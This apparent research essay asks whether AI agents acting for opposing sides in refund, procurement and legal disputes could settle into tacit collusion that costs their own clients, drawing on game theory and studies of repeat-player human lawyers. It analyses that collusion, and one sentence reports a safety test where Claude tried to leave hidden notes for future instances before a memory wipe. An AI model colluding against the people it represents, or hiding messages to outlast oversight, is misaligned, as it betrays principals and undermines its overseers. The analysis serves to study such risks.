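# Repeat-Player AI Agents in Adversarial Forums: Strategic Learning and Tacit Collusion

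## The question and the terms it needs

Companies and consumers have begun to hand negotiations, claims and complaints to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In a few markets, both sides now use agents. Two such agents may meet thousands of times, far more often than any two of the people they act for. Opponents who expect to meet again have reasons to treat each other differently than if they were meeting only once. The question is whether such agents would settle into cooperation that benefits them and harms the people they represent.

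Suppose one AI agent acts for several thousand online shoppers, another acts for several thousand small merchants, and they meet each day over a few hundred disputed orders. In each refund dispute, the shoppers' agent can press hard (with photographs, a chargeback through the card issuer, or a complaint to a regulator) or take the first tolerable offer. The merchants' agent can contest the claim line by line or pay half. Over time, both agents drift into taking the easier option, and nearly every dispute settles at half the price. A shopper whose 80-dollar jacket arrived torn, and who has the photographs to prove it, gets 40 dollars back. A merchant with a signed delivery receipt pays 40 dollars on a false claim. The shopper and the merchant both lose money, although neither agent ever proposed the arrangement, and the average payout may look normal.

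### Principals, advocates and the game between them

The shopper and the merchant are *principals*, the people or organisations an agent acts for. In a legal dispute, the principal is the client. The two agents are *advocates*. In each dispute, an advocate argues or bargains for one principal against another side, as a human lawyer does. An *adversarial forum* is any setting where opposed advocates contest an outcome, such as a lawsuit, a negotiation, a debate before a judge or a refund desk.

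An AI advocate's "payoff" means the rewards used to train it and the fees and costs of the company that runs it. The term does not assume that software wants anything. Going easy on an opponent may raise the payoff because the company earns a fee for each closed case and pays for the computing and staff time that a hard fight uses, or because training rewarded quick agreement. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) likens the problem of designing rewards to incomplete contracts in economics. A designer cannot write everything it wants into a reward, so an agent may optimise well and still optimise the wrong thing.

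The table illustrates the conflict with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the shoppers' advocate for a day's cases, and the second is the payoff to the merchants' advocate.

| | Merchants' advocate goes easy | Merchants' advocate fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoppers' advocate goes easy** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Shoppers' advocate fights** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An advocate that fights while its opponent goes easy wins at little cost and attracts more clients. When both fight, the costs use up most of the fees. The 80 dollars at stake between shopper and merchant are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses. The advocates' own game is not zero-sum, because two advocates that go easy both save the cost of fighting, which makes cooperation between them possible.

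If the advocates met only once, each would do best to fight. Mutual fighting is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If one advocate went soft while the other kept fighting, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual softness is not an equilibrium in a single meeting, because either advocate could switch to fighting and get 5 instead of 3.

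A *repeated game* is the same situation played again and again by players who can react to what happened before. How much those later reactions matter depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, going easy for a steady 3 points a day is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Suppose the other advocate would respond to one hard-fought day by fighting every day afterward. Fighting then brings 5 points today and 1 a day from tomorrow, worth 14 in all, so going easy is better. At a discount factor of 0.2, going easy is worth 3.75 and fighting is worth 5.25, so the truce fails.

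The truce depends on *enforcement*, a response that makes it unprofitable for a player to stop cooperating. But fighting every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so although the arithmetic proves that going easy can last, it does not prove that any two advocates would reach a truce.

Economists call this kind of cooperation *tacit collusion* when it harms someone else and the parties sustain it without an agreement, because of how they expect each other to react. *Collusion against principals* is the case in which opposing advocates benefit and one or more of their own principals are worse off.

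### Repeat players and one-shot players

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) classifies the parties to lawsuits by how often they expect to litigate. A *one-shot player* (Galanter's "one-shotter") goes to court only occasionally, like a spouse in a divorce, an injured motorist or a criminal defendant. A *repeat player*, such as an insurer, a prosecutor or a finance company, takes part in many similar disputes over time. Most real parties fall somewhere between the two. A pure repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough resources to pursue its long-run interests. A pure one-shot player has a claim that is either very large for the person who holds it or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing.

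Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player, several of which come from experience. A repeat player has seen the dispute before, so it writes the form contract, demands the deposit and keeps the records that will matter later. It has specialists at hand and spreads their cost over many cases. It also gets to know the people who run the forum. In one small claims court that Galanter cites, the clerk scheduled cases around the heavy users, came to know them over some months, and seemed more willing to believe the creditor than the debtor. A reputation for holding firm makes a repeat player's threats credible. And because no single case can ruin it, it can accept a bad loss now and then for a better total result across its cases, while an injured claimant with everything at stake has to guard against the worst result.

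The remaining advantages concern the rules. A repeat player can lobby for rules that suit it, can tell which rules will have an effect in practice, and can spend money to see them applied. It can also choose its lawsuits for the precedents they might set. Galanter's example is a dispute between car manufacturers and their dealers over a new statute. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 in lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future. It settled where the facts favoured the dealer and appealed where they did not. The dealers, who wanted money, took the settlements, so the courts heard a series of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

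Repeat players need not be rich. One-shot players also have an advantage, which Galanter notes in a footnote. Because they will never meet the opponent again, they can fight as hard as possible without fear of reprisal in a later case. The shopper with the torn jacket is in this position, but her advocate is not.

"Lawyers are themselves RPs," Galanter wrote, using his abbreviation for repeat players, and he doubted that hiring one would remove a one-shot client's disadvantage. The clients of an injury or criminal defence lawyer come and go, while the lawyer's permanent "client", as Galanter put it, is the forum, the opposite party, or the intermediary who supplies the cases. Where both parties are themselves repeat players, he expected few lawsuits, because they would settle informally to protect future profitable dealings. This is good for two firms that trade with each other every month,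 but less obviously good for two clients whose lawyers deal with each other that often. How much of this holds in practice is still disputed. A year later, in *Afterword*, Galanter reported court records in which organisations fared better than individuals, but he had no direct evidence that repeat-player advantages were the cause. *A Classic at 25*, a later commentary, holds that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing matters.

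### How separate cases become one game

Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999) point out in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* that one-shot players can acquire many of the repeat player's advantages by engaging a lawyer or an organisation that regularly handles similar cases. An AI advocate could offer the same thing to people whose claims are too small for any lawyer. A shopper with 80 dollars at stake, for example, might get an agent that has dealt with the same merchants ten thousand times. The agent is a repeat player by Galanter's test even if its client has only one case, because it handles a series of cases and the next may be minutes away.

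A repeated game requires more than frequent use. Something must also carry information from one case to the next, and at least four things could do this.

The most direct link between cases is memory, a stored record that the agent consults when a new case opens. If the record shows that the merchants' advocate fought hard yesterday, the shoppers' advocate can respond today. Vendors already advertise this kind of learning. GEP (2026), which sells procurement software, claims that its model learns from every exchange with a supplier which objections are real constraints and which are tactics. Agents might also shape their own records. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself before an expected memory wipe.

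Shared weights work differently, by making behaviour uniform. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds, and every copy of the model has the same ones. They don't record what happened in earlier cases, but a disposition to go easy, if the model has one, appears in all ten thousand cases at once. When both sides run the same model, each advocate faces a copy of itself. Hadfield and Koh also discuss agents that can read each other's source code. In theory, such agents can sustain cooperation even in a single meeting, because each program can make its move depend on what the other is built to do.

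Retraining links cases more slowly. An operator collects the results of past disputes and trains the next version of the agent on them. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and repeats those that earned more reward. Actions that earned more reward across the whole series of disputes therefore become more common, and no single copy needs to remember earlier cases. The agent's reaction to a week of hard-fought disputes may not come until the next release, which makes it a clumsy way to enforce tacit collusion.

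Finally, visible records let opponents react to an agent's past behavior even if they have never faced it before. They can use a platform's log of outcomes, or a published settlement rate for each vendor's agent, to judge what to expect before the first message. This works only if they know which agent they are facing.

A frozen model with no memory, no visible history and no retraining would treat every dispute as its first. It would be a repeat player only in the sense that it takes part in many disputes. An operator or a platform can add or withhold each of the four links.

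### Three kinds of cooperation

Some cooperation between opposing advocates helps both clients. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) describes a trade Walmart offered its suppliers. Walmart wanted discounts for early payment, or more time to pay. In return, it offered to replace its right to end a contract without notice with a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days. Both sides gain if the supplier values security more than a small discount. Two claims agents that exchange documents early and settle a clear case the same afternoon also help both clients.

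A price cartel harms people outside it. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, playing against each other repeatedly, came to charge more than they would have under competition. They also point to evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Such an algorithm may serve its principal, the seller, extremely well, but buyers pay the higher prices.

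In the refund case, the advocates' own clients bear the loss. Galanter quotes a study of injury lawyers who negotiate repeatedly with the same insurance companies. According to the study, getting the most from the whole series of cases can conflict with getting the most from the current one. The AI version would be an advocate that accepts 40 dollars for the torn jacket because holding out would hurt its results in a few hundred other disputes.

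Splitting the price can be good or poor advocacy, depending on the evidence. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a split is sensible because both clients avoid a costly argument over an uncertain result. When the shopper has clear photographs, it gives away half of what she could have had. Her consent doesn't show that her agent served her well. Her *reservation value*, the worst terms she would accept before walking away, may be only 20 dollars, because without an agent she would have given up on the claim. She would then be content with 40 dollars even if her agent had represented her poorly. The fair comparison is with what a loyal advocate of equal skill would have obtained on the same evidence, which is hard to observe.

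The distinction also matters for remedies. Making agents more loyal to their principals would help the shopper but not the customers of a cartel, whose members' agents are already loyal.

### Where AI advocates already work

Most current deployments have an AI on one side and people on the other. In 2022 Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts, with suppliers choosing from a scripted menu. According to Eidenmüller, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers who took part, saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated, and extended payment terms to an average of 35 days.

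Pine sells consumers an agent that handles bills, refunds, warranty claims, chargebacks and insurance premiums. It phones the company, waits on hold and, according to Pine, negotiates with the human representative who answers. The refund case would need a second agent on the company's side. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* proposes a channel through which consumers' agents could deal with companies directly.

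Both sides of a health insurance dispute can use AI. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) reports that insurers use it to deny care, and patients can use it to appeal. But a chatbot that helps a patient with one appeal is not necessarily a standing advocate that returns to the same insurer. In hospital billing, the complaint is that AI makes one side fight harder. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that studies from insurers blame providers' AI billing tools for higher health costs, while the firms that make the tools blame the billing system.

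The American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) offer an AI arbitrator, with human oversight, for two-party construction cases that run on documents alone. It decides the dispute rather than representing either party. AI that acts for one party is further along in contract work, but Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic's Project Deal* notes that although many companies use AI contract review, it does not yet run autonomously between both parties.

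Agents have represented both sides of a deal in demonstrations and in one commercial market. In November 2023 the British company Luminance had its model negotiate a non-disclosure agreement for both parties, as Eidenmüller recounts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave agents to both buyers and sellers in a one-week staff pilot. The commercial market is Keelvar, a platform where suppliers bid to sell large firms freight, packaging and similar goods. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) gives the company's own figures. Software agents run about 90% of the buying events there. Suppliers' agents first bid to buyers' agents in December 2025, in 74 events. By July 2026 the monthly number had reached 1,420, about 8% of that month's total.

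Repetition is one reason to use AI agents. Holland finds supplier agents where similar requests arrive often and prices follow a formula, and Eidenmüller expects the most benefit from full automation where a large company conducts the same simple negotiation many times. AI advocates therefore tend to be adopted first in the markets where a repeated game is most likely.

Keelvar still differs from the refund case in three important ways. A supplier sets its pricing rules in advance and its agent applies them to each request, so the agent's reactions are mostly ones written by a person. The principal is also a repeat player, a firm that sees the results of hundreds of bids and can change the rules when the results are poor. And when several suppliers' agents bid for the same order, the more obvious danger is that they stop undercutting one another, which would be a cartel at the buyer's expense.

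## What repeated dealing between human lawyers does to their clients

Lawyers faced the same opponents in case after case long before AI advocates existed. Economists who studied lawsuits mostly left this out and modeled a lawsuit as a game between two parties without lawyers. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, included the lawyers and asked whether they make disputes worse, as most of the public believed, or help clients who do not trust each other to cooperate. They concluded that lawyers can do either, depending on what reputations they can build and how they are paid.

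### A dispute over 100 dollars

The model starts without lawyers. Two people, Able and Baker, dispute how to divide $100, and a judge will decide. Each has some information that helps their own case and some that hurts it. Each gives the judge and the other side a sealed envelope of information. A party cooperates by including everything relevant. If a party leaves out the damaging part, the opponent must spend $15 to uncover some of it, and can never uncover all of it.

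If both disclose, neither spends anything and the judge gives each $50. If both hide, the judge knows less about each but still divides the money equally. Each has spent $15, so each keeps $35. If only Baker hides, the judge sees all of Able's weak points and only some of Baker's, and awards Baker $70 and Able $30. Able spent $15 on prying, so Able ends with $15.

| Able's money, Baker's money | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
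|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | 50, 50 | 15, 70 |
| **Able hides** | 70, 15 | 35, 35 |

If Baker discloses, Able gets $50 by disclosing and $70 by hiding. If Baker hides, Able gets $15 by disclosing and $35 by hiding. Able therefore gets $20 more by hiding whatever Baker does, and Baker faces the same choice. Both hide and get $35 each, when they could have had $50 each by disclosing. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The two refund advocates' payoffs have the same structure, but here the players are the clients and the money is theirs, so cooperation benefits both clients.

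Able and Baker could try signing an agreement to disclose. That works for simple matters, such as a limit on the number of witnesses each side may question before trial, but a promise to hand over all relevant information is much harder to enforce. Gilson and Mnookin distinguish between observable and verifiable misconduct. Baker's evasion is observable if Able can tell that it happened, and verifiable only if Able can prove it to a court. The judge knows less about what is in Baker's files than Baker does. A general court rule requiring everyone to disclose runs into the same difficulty.

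Able and Baker also cannot sustain cooperation by rewarding each other's good behaviour within the lawsuit. A single case contains many small encounters, including each request for documents and each motion, but both can see roughly where the case will end. In the last encounter there is no future cooperation to protect, so both hide. Knowing this, they have no reason to be open in the encounter before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one. Cooperation can survive in a repeated game when there is always a good enough chance of another round. Lawyers may have that chance even when their clients sue each other only once.

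### Hiring a lawyer as a promise

Suppose some lawyers have a reputation for conducting cases cooperatively, while others, whom Gilson and Mnookin call gladiators, always fight. The game now has an earlier stage, in which each client picks a lawyer and reveals the choice before the lawsuit starts. A client who picked a cooperative lawyer and finds a gladiator on the other side can switch lawyers at no cost, but nobody can switch once the lawsuit is under way.

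If Able and Baker both pick cooperative lawyers, each gets $50. If Baker picks a gladiator, Able switches to a gladiator too, and each gets $35, the same as if Able had hired a gladiator from the start. Able therefore never loses by starting with a cooperative lawyer and sometimes gains $15. The two outcomes in which one side discloses and the other takes advantage are no longer possible. Hiring a cooperative lawyer lets a client make a credible promise to play fair, which the client could not do alone.

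The rules are more realistic than they look. A plaintiff's lawyer signs the complaint, so the defendant immediately learns who the lawyer is. The defendant needs a lawyer even to ask for more time to answer. Switching lawyers costs little in the first weeks, before the lawyer has learned the case. After that, the client would have to pay a second lawyer to learn it from scratch. Clients can still fire a lawyer mid-case, but the cost discourages it.

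The lawyer must also earn more from cooperating than from cheating. In the example, a cooperative outcome is worth $15 more to each client than a fight, so a client could pay a cooperative lawyer a premium from that gain. But a client whose opponent is disclosing honestly would gain $20 if the client's own lawyer secretly started hiding information, and could offer the lawyer a bribe of up to that amount. Suppose the premium is $10 a case. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the refund example, the premiums on all the lawyer's future cases are worth $90 today, far more than the bribe. With a discount factor of 0.2, they are worth only $2.50, and a $20 bribe would be worth taking. The break-even point is a discount factor of two-thirds. A lawyer close to retirement may fall below it, and Gilson and Mnookin note that lawyers tend to get their biggest cases late in their careers.

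All this assumes that someone notices when a cooperative lawyer cheats. The client usually can't, but the opposing lawyer can, because they know the case and are the target of the evasions. Opposing lawyers can therefore police each other without proving anything in court, by telling other lawyers, who will then stop treating the offender as cooperative.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin that many clients have to ask their own lawyer whether the other side has hired a cooperator or a gladiator. A cooperative lawyer who answers "gladiator" loses the client, and so has a reason to lie. Gilson and Mnookin reply that a client who then suffers the $15 outcome may work out what happened, which would damage the lawyer's reputation.

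### How the arrangement fails

The more familiar of the two dangers Gilson and Mnookin describe is that opposing lawyers collude to prolong a case because a long case pays them both. Each lawyer is supposed to report the other's misconduct, so nobody is left to report it when both take part. Each client believes that both lawyers are cooperative but ends up with $35. The remaining $30 goes to legal work that neither client needed.

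From outside, collusion of this kind looks like a bitter fight. The lawyers file motion after motion, and each client sees a lawyer contesting every point. The lawyers don't have to agree to do this. Each can file the next motion expecting the other to answer it, and both bill for the hours. In the refund case, the agents colluded by going easy on each other because a hard fight cost their operators money, whereas lawyers who bill by the hour earn more from a hard fight. How harsh or mild two advocates are with each other therefore doesn't show whether they served their clients.

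How long two lawyers could keep this up depends partly on whether their clients notice. In a footnote, Gilson and Mnookin wonder whether clients would really fail to see that a case they expected to be cooperative had become a bitter fight. They suggest that a client is more likely to notice if it employs in-house lawyers to watch the outside ones. Large companies do this, but someone getting divorced has no in-house lawyers.

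The other danger is a client who is too important to refuse. A lawyer working alone can handle only a few large cases at once, so one client may supply much of the lawyer's income and can threaten to leave unless the lawyer hides evidence. Gilson and Mnookin give two examples of this dependence from fraud scandals of the period. The auditors who missed the fraud at the insurer Equity Funding earned more than 40% of their revenue from that client, and the law firm of the leasing company OPM reportedly earned 60 to 70% of its revenue from OPM. When a lawyer gives way in a lawsuit, the immediate victim is the opposing client, so this is not collusion against principals. It can still leave both clients worse off, because an opponent who foresees the betrayal will hire a gladiator from the start, and each side will again receive $35.

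Law firms help with both problems, up to a point. A firm stakes the reputation of all its lawyers on each case, so it has reason to monitor them, and it usually has enough clients that no single one can threaten it. It also outlives its members, which deals with the problem of retirement. But individual lawyers run the cases, and many firms reward them for the hours they bill. A senior associate hoping to make partner has some say in how many documents to demand, and gains from demanding more. Lawyers who create needless conflict get most of the benefit but share the damage to the firm's reputation with all their colleagues.

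Some economists doubt that hiring lawyers helps. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* studies disputes in which lawyers are optional, and treats hiring one as the uncooperative move. Each side does so hoping to gain an advantage, or fearing that the other will. The paper finds that the parties had strong individual incentives to hire a lawyer in New Jersey wage arbitration, dismissal grievances, court-run arbitration in Pittsburgh and California child custody disputes. Gilson and Mnookin, answering an earlier version by the economists Ashenfelter and Bloom, confine their own model to disputes in which both sides must have a lawyer. They add that if hiring lawyers were only a prisoner's dilemma, the parties could escape it under a rule that made them announce early whether they would use one. Since nobody seems to have adopted this simple rule, they suspect that the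 parties' reasons for hiring lawyers are more complicated.

### Evidence from a classroom, interviews and court files

In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) tested the model on 86 Harvard Law School students, who played for real money. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. One agent always cooperated, one always fought, and a third followed any mixture of moves the student wrote down in advance. Over the ten rounds, two students with cooperating agents earned $5 each, and two with fighting agents earned $3 each. When a cooperator met a fighter, the cooperator's student earned $1 and the fighter's earned $7.

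Forty of the students could not change their agent after choosing one, and only 7 of them (17.5%) chose the cooperative agent. The other 46 played with the extra stage, which let a student who had picked the cooperative agent switch if they faced a different type. Of these, 35 (76.1%) chose the cooperative agent. The share of individual moves that were cooperative, including moves by the mixed agents, was 39% in the first group and 80.4% in the second.

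Nine students in the second group faced an uncooperative agent, and all nine switched from their cooperative agent to an uncooperative one. The option to switch, taken alone, therefore increases conflict, because it lets clients respond to an uncooperative agent with one of their own. Cooperation still rose because so many more students chose a cooperative agent at the start once they knew that they could not be exploited.

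The agents, however, were fixed rules on a sheet of paper. They earned no fees and had no future business, so they could neither collude nor give in to a client, and the experimenters guaranteed their reputations. Croson and Mnookin call these conditions demanding and say they did not test whether real litigation meets them. The students' choices are good evidence that clients want credible cooperation when they can get it, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether lawyers actually provide it.

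Gilson and Mnookin studied cooperation between opposing family lawyers in California. Mnookin talked with 20 specialists at a retreat in 1992. The following spring, he and an assistant held longer interviews with five members of the Northern California chapter of the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers, three with a reputation for solving problems and two with a reputation for fighting. The members all knew one another and agreed on who had which reputation. The cooperative ones earned more than half of their income from cases in which another member represented the other spouse. In those cases they usually exchanged documents informally and rarely insisted on sworn questioning. Several said they turned away clients who wanted an all-out fight. One former president of the Academy had promised himself for his 60th birthday that he would never again take a case against a Los Angeles firm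 that employed only fighters.

This fits the model well, perhaps a little too well, since it comes from interviews in which a handful of lawyers described themselves, and the divorcing spouses were not interviewed. A divorce lawyer who avoids hard fights with a colleague of twenty years would describe the practice this way whether or not the client lost part of the house because of it.

Commercial litigation had instead become less cooperative, for reasons that make it harder to infer lawyers' motives from their conduct. In New York during the 1970s, a defendant who owed money and lost in court paid interest of at most 6% for the period before judgment. Market rates were 10.5% in late 1974 and 21.5% six years later. At the later rate, a company that owed a million dollars could gain up to $155,000 from a year's delay, before legal costs. Its lawyer served it loyally by obstructing the case,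 and a cooperative lawyer would have been a poor choice, because the two clients had no mutual gain to share.

Honest mistakes also cause fights. Most litigators told Gilson and Mnookin's generation of researchers that they played *tit for tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. This strategy won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which each player could see the other's moves clearly. In litigation, a lawyer may mistake a reasonable objection for obstruction and retaliate, and the two sides may then keep retaliating for the rest of the case. When other researchers repeated the tournament with random errors, tit for tat came eighth of 13 strategies, and a more forgiving strategy won. Lawyers who know each other well should make fewer such mistakes, and Gilson and Mnookin thought this partly explained why litigation became nastier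 as the profession grew. The number of American law firms with more than 50 lawyers rose from 38 in the late 1950s to 508 by 1985.

If repeated dealing helps in the way the model suggests, the effect should appear in court records. In *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, Johnston and Waldfogel (2002) identified the lawyers and firms on each side of about 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The same two litigants rarely met twice, but lawyers often faced each other again. Cases between lawyers who met repeatedly in the data ended sooner and were more likely to settle. Johnston and Waldfogel accounted for how fast each lawyer generally worked, so the result reflects something about the pair of lawyers and not just their individual speed.

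In *A Classic at 25*, published before this study, Richard Lempert doubted whether anyone had shown that repeat playing matters. The Pennsylvania cases partly answer him, since repeated dealing between lawyers does seem to be associated with a difference in how cases end. They don't resolve his doubt about whether it changes who gains, which is the question Galanter's theory addressed.

### Why a fast settlement proves so little

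Suppose an injured motorist has a claim worth $60,000 on the evidence, and her lawyer and the insurer's lawyer have settled forty cases together. The lawyers might exchange the medical records in the first month, agree on the facts and settle in the fourth month for $58,000. Or her lawyer, not wanting to upset a comfortable relationship, might skip the specialist's report and settle for $40,000, also in the fourth month. The court file would be the same either way, showing only that the case settled after four months.

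Adding up the clients' gains would not reveal the difference between the two versions, because the $18,000 that the motorist loses in the second goes to the insurer. Both clients also save the cost of a trial, so together they are better off than if they had fought, which is all that the efficiency argument for settlement requires. But the motorist has paid for the lawyers' good relations. The insurer's lawyer may return the favour next month by overpaying a weak claim, and the average settlement over a year could then look normal, as at the refund desk.

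Clients also choose their lawyers, and their choices can produce the same statistics. According to the Californian interviews, spouses who wanted a peaceful divorce tended to hire peaceful lawyers. If such clients are common, some of the quick settlements between familiar lawyers happen because the clients wanted them, and the lawyers' familiarity has less effect than it seems to.

Gilson and Mnookin feared that lawyers who met often would collude by prolonging sham fights to run up their hours. This was probably not the main effect of repeated dealing in the Pennsylvania court, because those lawyers' cases were shorter than others. Either honest cooperation or a habit of settling for too little would produce the pattern that Johnston and Waldfogel found. To separate these two explanations, a researcher would need the settlement amounts, the lawyers' fees and an independent measure of each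 claim's strength.

### Former colleagues on opposite sides

Uribe, Sytch and Kim (2019), in *When Friends Become Foes*, came closer to measuring what clients gain or lose, though for a particular kind of lawyer and client. They studied 4,913 American lawsuits over patents, trademarks and copyrights, filed from 2000 to 2015, in which 21,757 outside lawyers acted for 11,206 companies. They focused on opposing lawyers who had worked on the same side of an earlier case, usually while at different firms.

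Where the companies had never sued each other before, the estimated chance of a trial fell from 19% when none of the opposing lawyers had once worked together to about 5% when all of them had. Where the companies had already been in court against each other, the chance rose between the same two extremes, to about 27%, and the case lasted about 30 months longer. However, all the opposing lawyers had worked together in only 34 lawsuits. In the more ordinary situation where a fifth of them had, the chance of a trial was 14% if the companies had no history of litigation and 18% if they did.

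Uribe and colleagues attribute the reversal to clients' suspicion. A company that hates its opponent may doubt its lawyer's loyalty when it learns that the lawyer is a former colleague of the other side's lawyer. The lawyer responds by being conspicuously difficult. In more than 50 interviews, lawyers and judges described refusals of small courtesies, such as moving a hearing by a day because someone's child was ill. The researchers then counted the entries in each court file that recorded an agreement between the two sides. Former colleagues with hostile clients made fewer such agreements. This accounted for 8 to 24% of the effect on trials, depending on how the researchers defined a hostile or competing pair of clients, so most of the effect came through something they did not measure.

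Here, clients lost money because their lawyers tried too hard to look loyal. Uribe and colleagues looked at how share prices moved when a lawsuit ended. For companies that had sued each other before and whose lawyers had once worked together, the average loss in market value exceeded $120 million. They found no clear loss for companies that merely competed in the same industry or technology. A client that demands visible aggression as proof of its lawyer's loyalty may therefore get a worse result.

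Uribe and colleagues did not think these lawyers were colluding to run up fees. Lawyers who wanted to bill more hours without losing control of the outcome would drag a case out and then settle it, but former colleagues with hostile clients went to trial more often, and trial outcomes are uncertain. It would also be difficult for many lawyers to coordinate such a scheme while companies with a great deal at stake were watching. The argument is persuasive for former colleagues but weaker where clients are small and have nobody to check the bills.

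The same data give a less reassuring result for lawyers who had previously opposed each other, as two standing AI advocates would have. Uribe and colleagues included this history only as a control variable. The odds of a trial were roughly half as high when all of the opposing lawyers had faced each other before as when none had. Such cases also lasted somewhat longer, although the statistical support for this is weak, and the clients' share returns when the case ended were 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower. This is close to the pattern the researchers said collusion would produce.

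This evidence does not support a strong conclusion. Lawyers who have faced each other before tend to represent clients who have too, and companies that sue each other repeatedly may differ from other companies in ways the statistics do not capture. The finding that cases lasted longer is also hard to reconcile with Johnston and Waldfogel's finding that cases between repeat pairs in Pennsylvania were shorter. Still, this is one of the few studies to relate lawyers' past encounters to a measure of what their clients got, and its results do not favour the clients.

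### Mass litigation

The human lawyers who most resemble an AI advocate with thousands of principals work in *multidistrict litigation*. When many people across the United States sue over the same drug, device or disaster, a panel of judges can send all the federal cases to one judge for the stage before trial. That judge appoints a small group of lead lawyers to run the litigation for all the plaintiffs. Fewer than 3% of the cases go back to the courts they came from, because most settle. By 2014 these proceedings made up 36% of the pending federal civil caseload.

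The plaintiffs are one-shot players who cannot fire the lead lawyers in the ordinary way, while the lead lawyers and the defence lawyers meet repeatedly. Burch and Williams (2017), in *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*, mapped these connections in 73 product liability and sales practices proceedings covering more than 312,500 lawsuits. Judges kept appointing the same people as lead lawyers. Every proceeding that settled was led in part by at least one of the five best-connected lawyers. At a hearing in 2013, one plaintiffs' lawyer recommended his group to the judge by saying it worked "collegially and cooperatively with every single person sitting at that defense table."

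Burch and Williams then read the settlements they could find. Every one contained at least one term that helped the defendant close the litigation, for example by making the deal depend on a very high share of plaintiffs accepting it. Nearly all contained a term that increased the lead lawyers' fees for work done on behalf of the whole group. Plaintiffs' lawyers normally take a percentage of what their client recovers, which gives them a reason to recover more. But a lawyer who negotiates a fee with the defendant has a reason to bargain for that fee as well. Burch and Williams fear that lead lawyers help defendants end the litigation in exchange for higher fees, leaving plaintiffs with a poor offer they can hardly refuse.

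Judges value teamwork when they appoint leaders, which discourages other plaintiffs' lawyers from objecting, since a lawyer who makes trouble now may miss the next appointment. Burch's later book, *Mass Tort Deals*, describes connected lawyers who impose financial penalties on those who break ranks, much as a cartel would. These threats enforce cooperation as punishment does in a repeated game, but among lawyers on the same side. The supposed bargain with the defence needs no punishment, because each side receives its benefit within the same deal.

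The evidence on the settlements is thinner than the number of lawsuits suggests. According to Burch's slides for a talk (2020), 34 of the 73 proceedings ended in private settlements outside a class action, and the terms were public in only 10 of those 34. Those 10 proceedings produced 13 settlements, covering more than 65,000 federal lawsuits. Burch and Williams's finding concerns what the deals contained and who designed them. They concede that they cannot show whether repeat players got better or worse results for clients, because hardly any figures exist for what the plaintiffs would otherwise have received.

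Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, accept that the risks are real but dispute the comparison with a cartel. In an ordinary market, buyers gain when sellers compete. Injured plaintiffs buy legal services, but they also sell the defendant an end to the litigation. A defendant will often pay extra to be rid of all the claims at once, and only a united group of plaintiffs can offer that. If their lawyers undercut and obstruct one another, the plaintiffs lose the most valuable thing they have to sell. The defendant is also almost always a repeat player with repeat-player lawyers, and an inexperienced lawyer with little capital is a poor match for them.

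On this view, a closure term is not evidence that the lead lawyers betrayed the plaintiffs, because closure is what the plaintiffs were selling. Suppose a thousand claims are worth $50 million if the defendant settles them one by one, and the defendant would pay $55 million to settle them all together. The plaintiffs come out $3 million ahead if the lead lawyers' extra fees are $2 million, but $3 million behind if those fees are $8 million. The settlement would contain a closure term and a fee term in either case. Burch and Williams are therefore arguing with Bradt and Rave over the same clauses, and the amounts that would resolve the disagreement are mostly secret. The fee terms look harder to defend than the closure terms, because the defendant has no obvious reason to care how the plaintiffs' lawyers are paid unless it gets something in return.

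A settlement that is good in total can still leave some plaintiffs worse off. Injuries differ, as do the laws and juries of the states where people sued, so some plaintiffs would have won far more on their own than a general settlement offers them. Bradt and Rave admit this and describe it as a paradox. Lead lawyers are effective because they can manage thousands of cases together, giving ground in some to gain in others, much as a large company does. But this also endangers the plaintiffs whose cases they give up.

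Multidistrict litigation restrains the lawyers a little, because each plaintiff formally keeps a separate lawsuit and must agree to any settlement of it. Bradt and Rave call this an imperfect constraint, and in earlier work they argued that the judge should tell plaintiffs whether an offer looks fair and warn them of possible disloyalty. They oppose going much further. Giving each plaintiff full control would make it harder for a lawyer to sacrifice anyone, but it would also stop the lawyers from bargaining for the group, while the defendants who have been lobbying for such reforms would keep their own bargaining ability.

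## When cooperation pays the advocates and costs the clients

Court files rarely show what a client would have received from a lawyer who fought harder. An economic model avoids this problem because the economist specifies every payoff, including those nobody can observe in a real dispute. The model can show how patient two advocates must be to keep colluding, and which ways of paying them would make collusion worthwhile.

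### How patient the advocates must be

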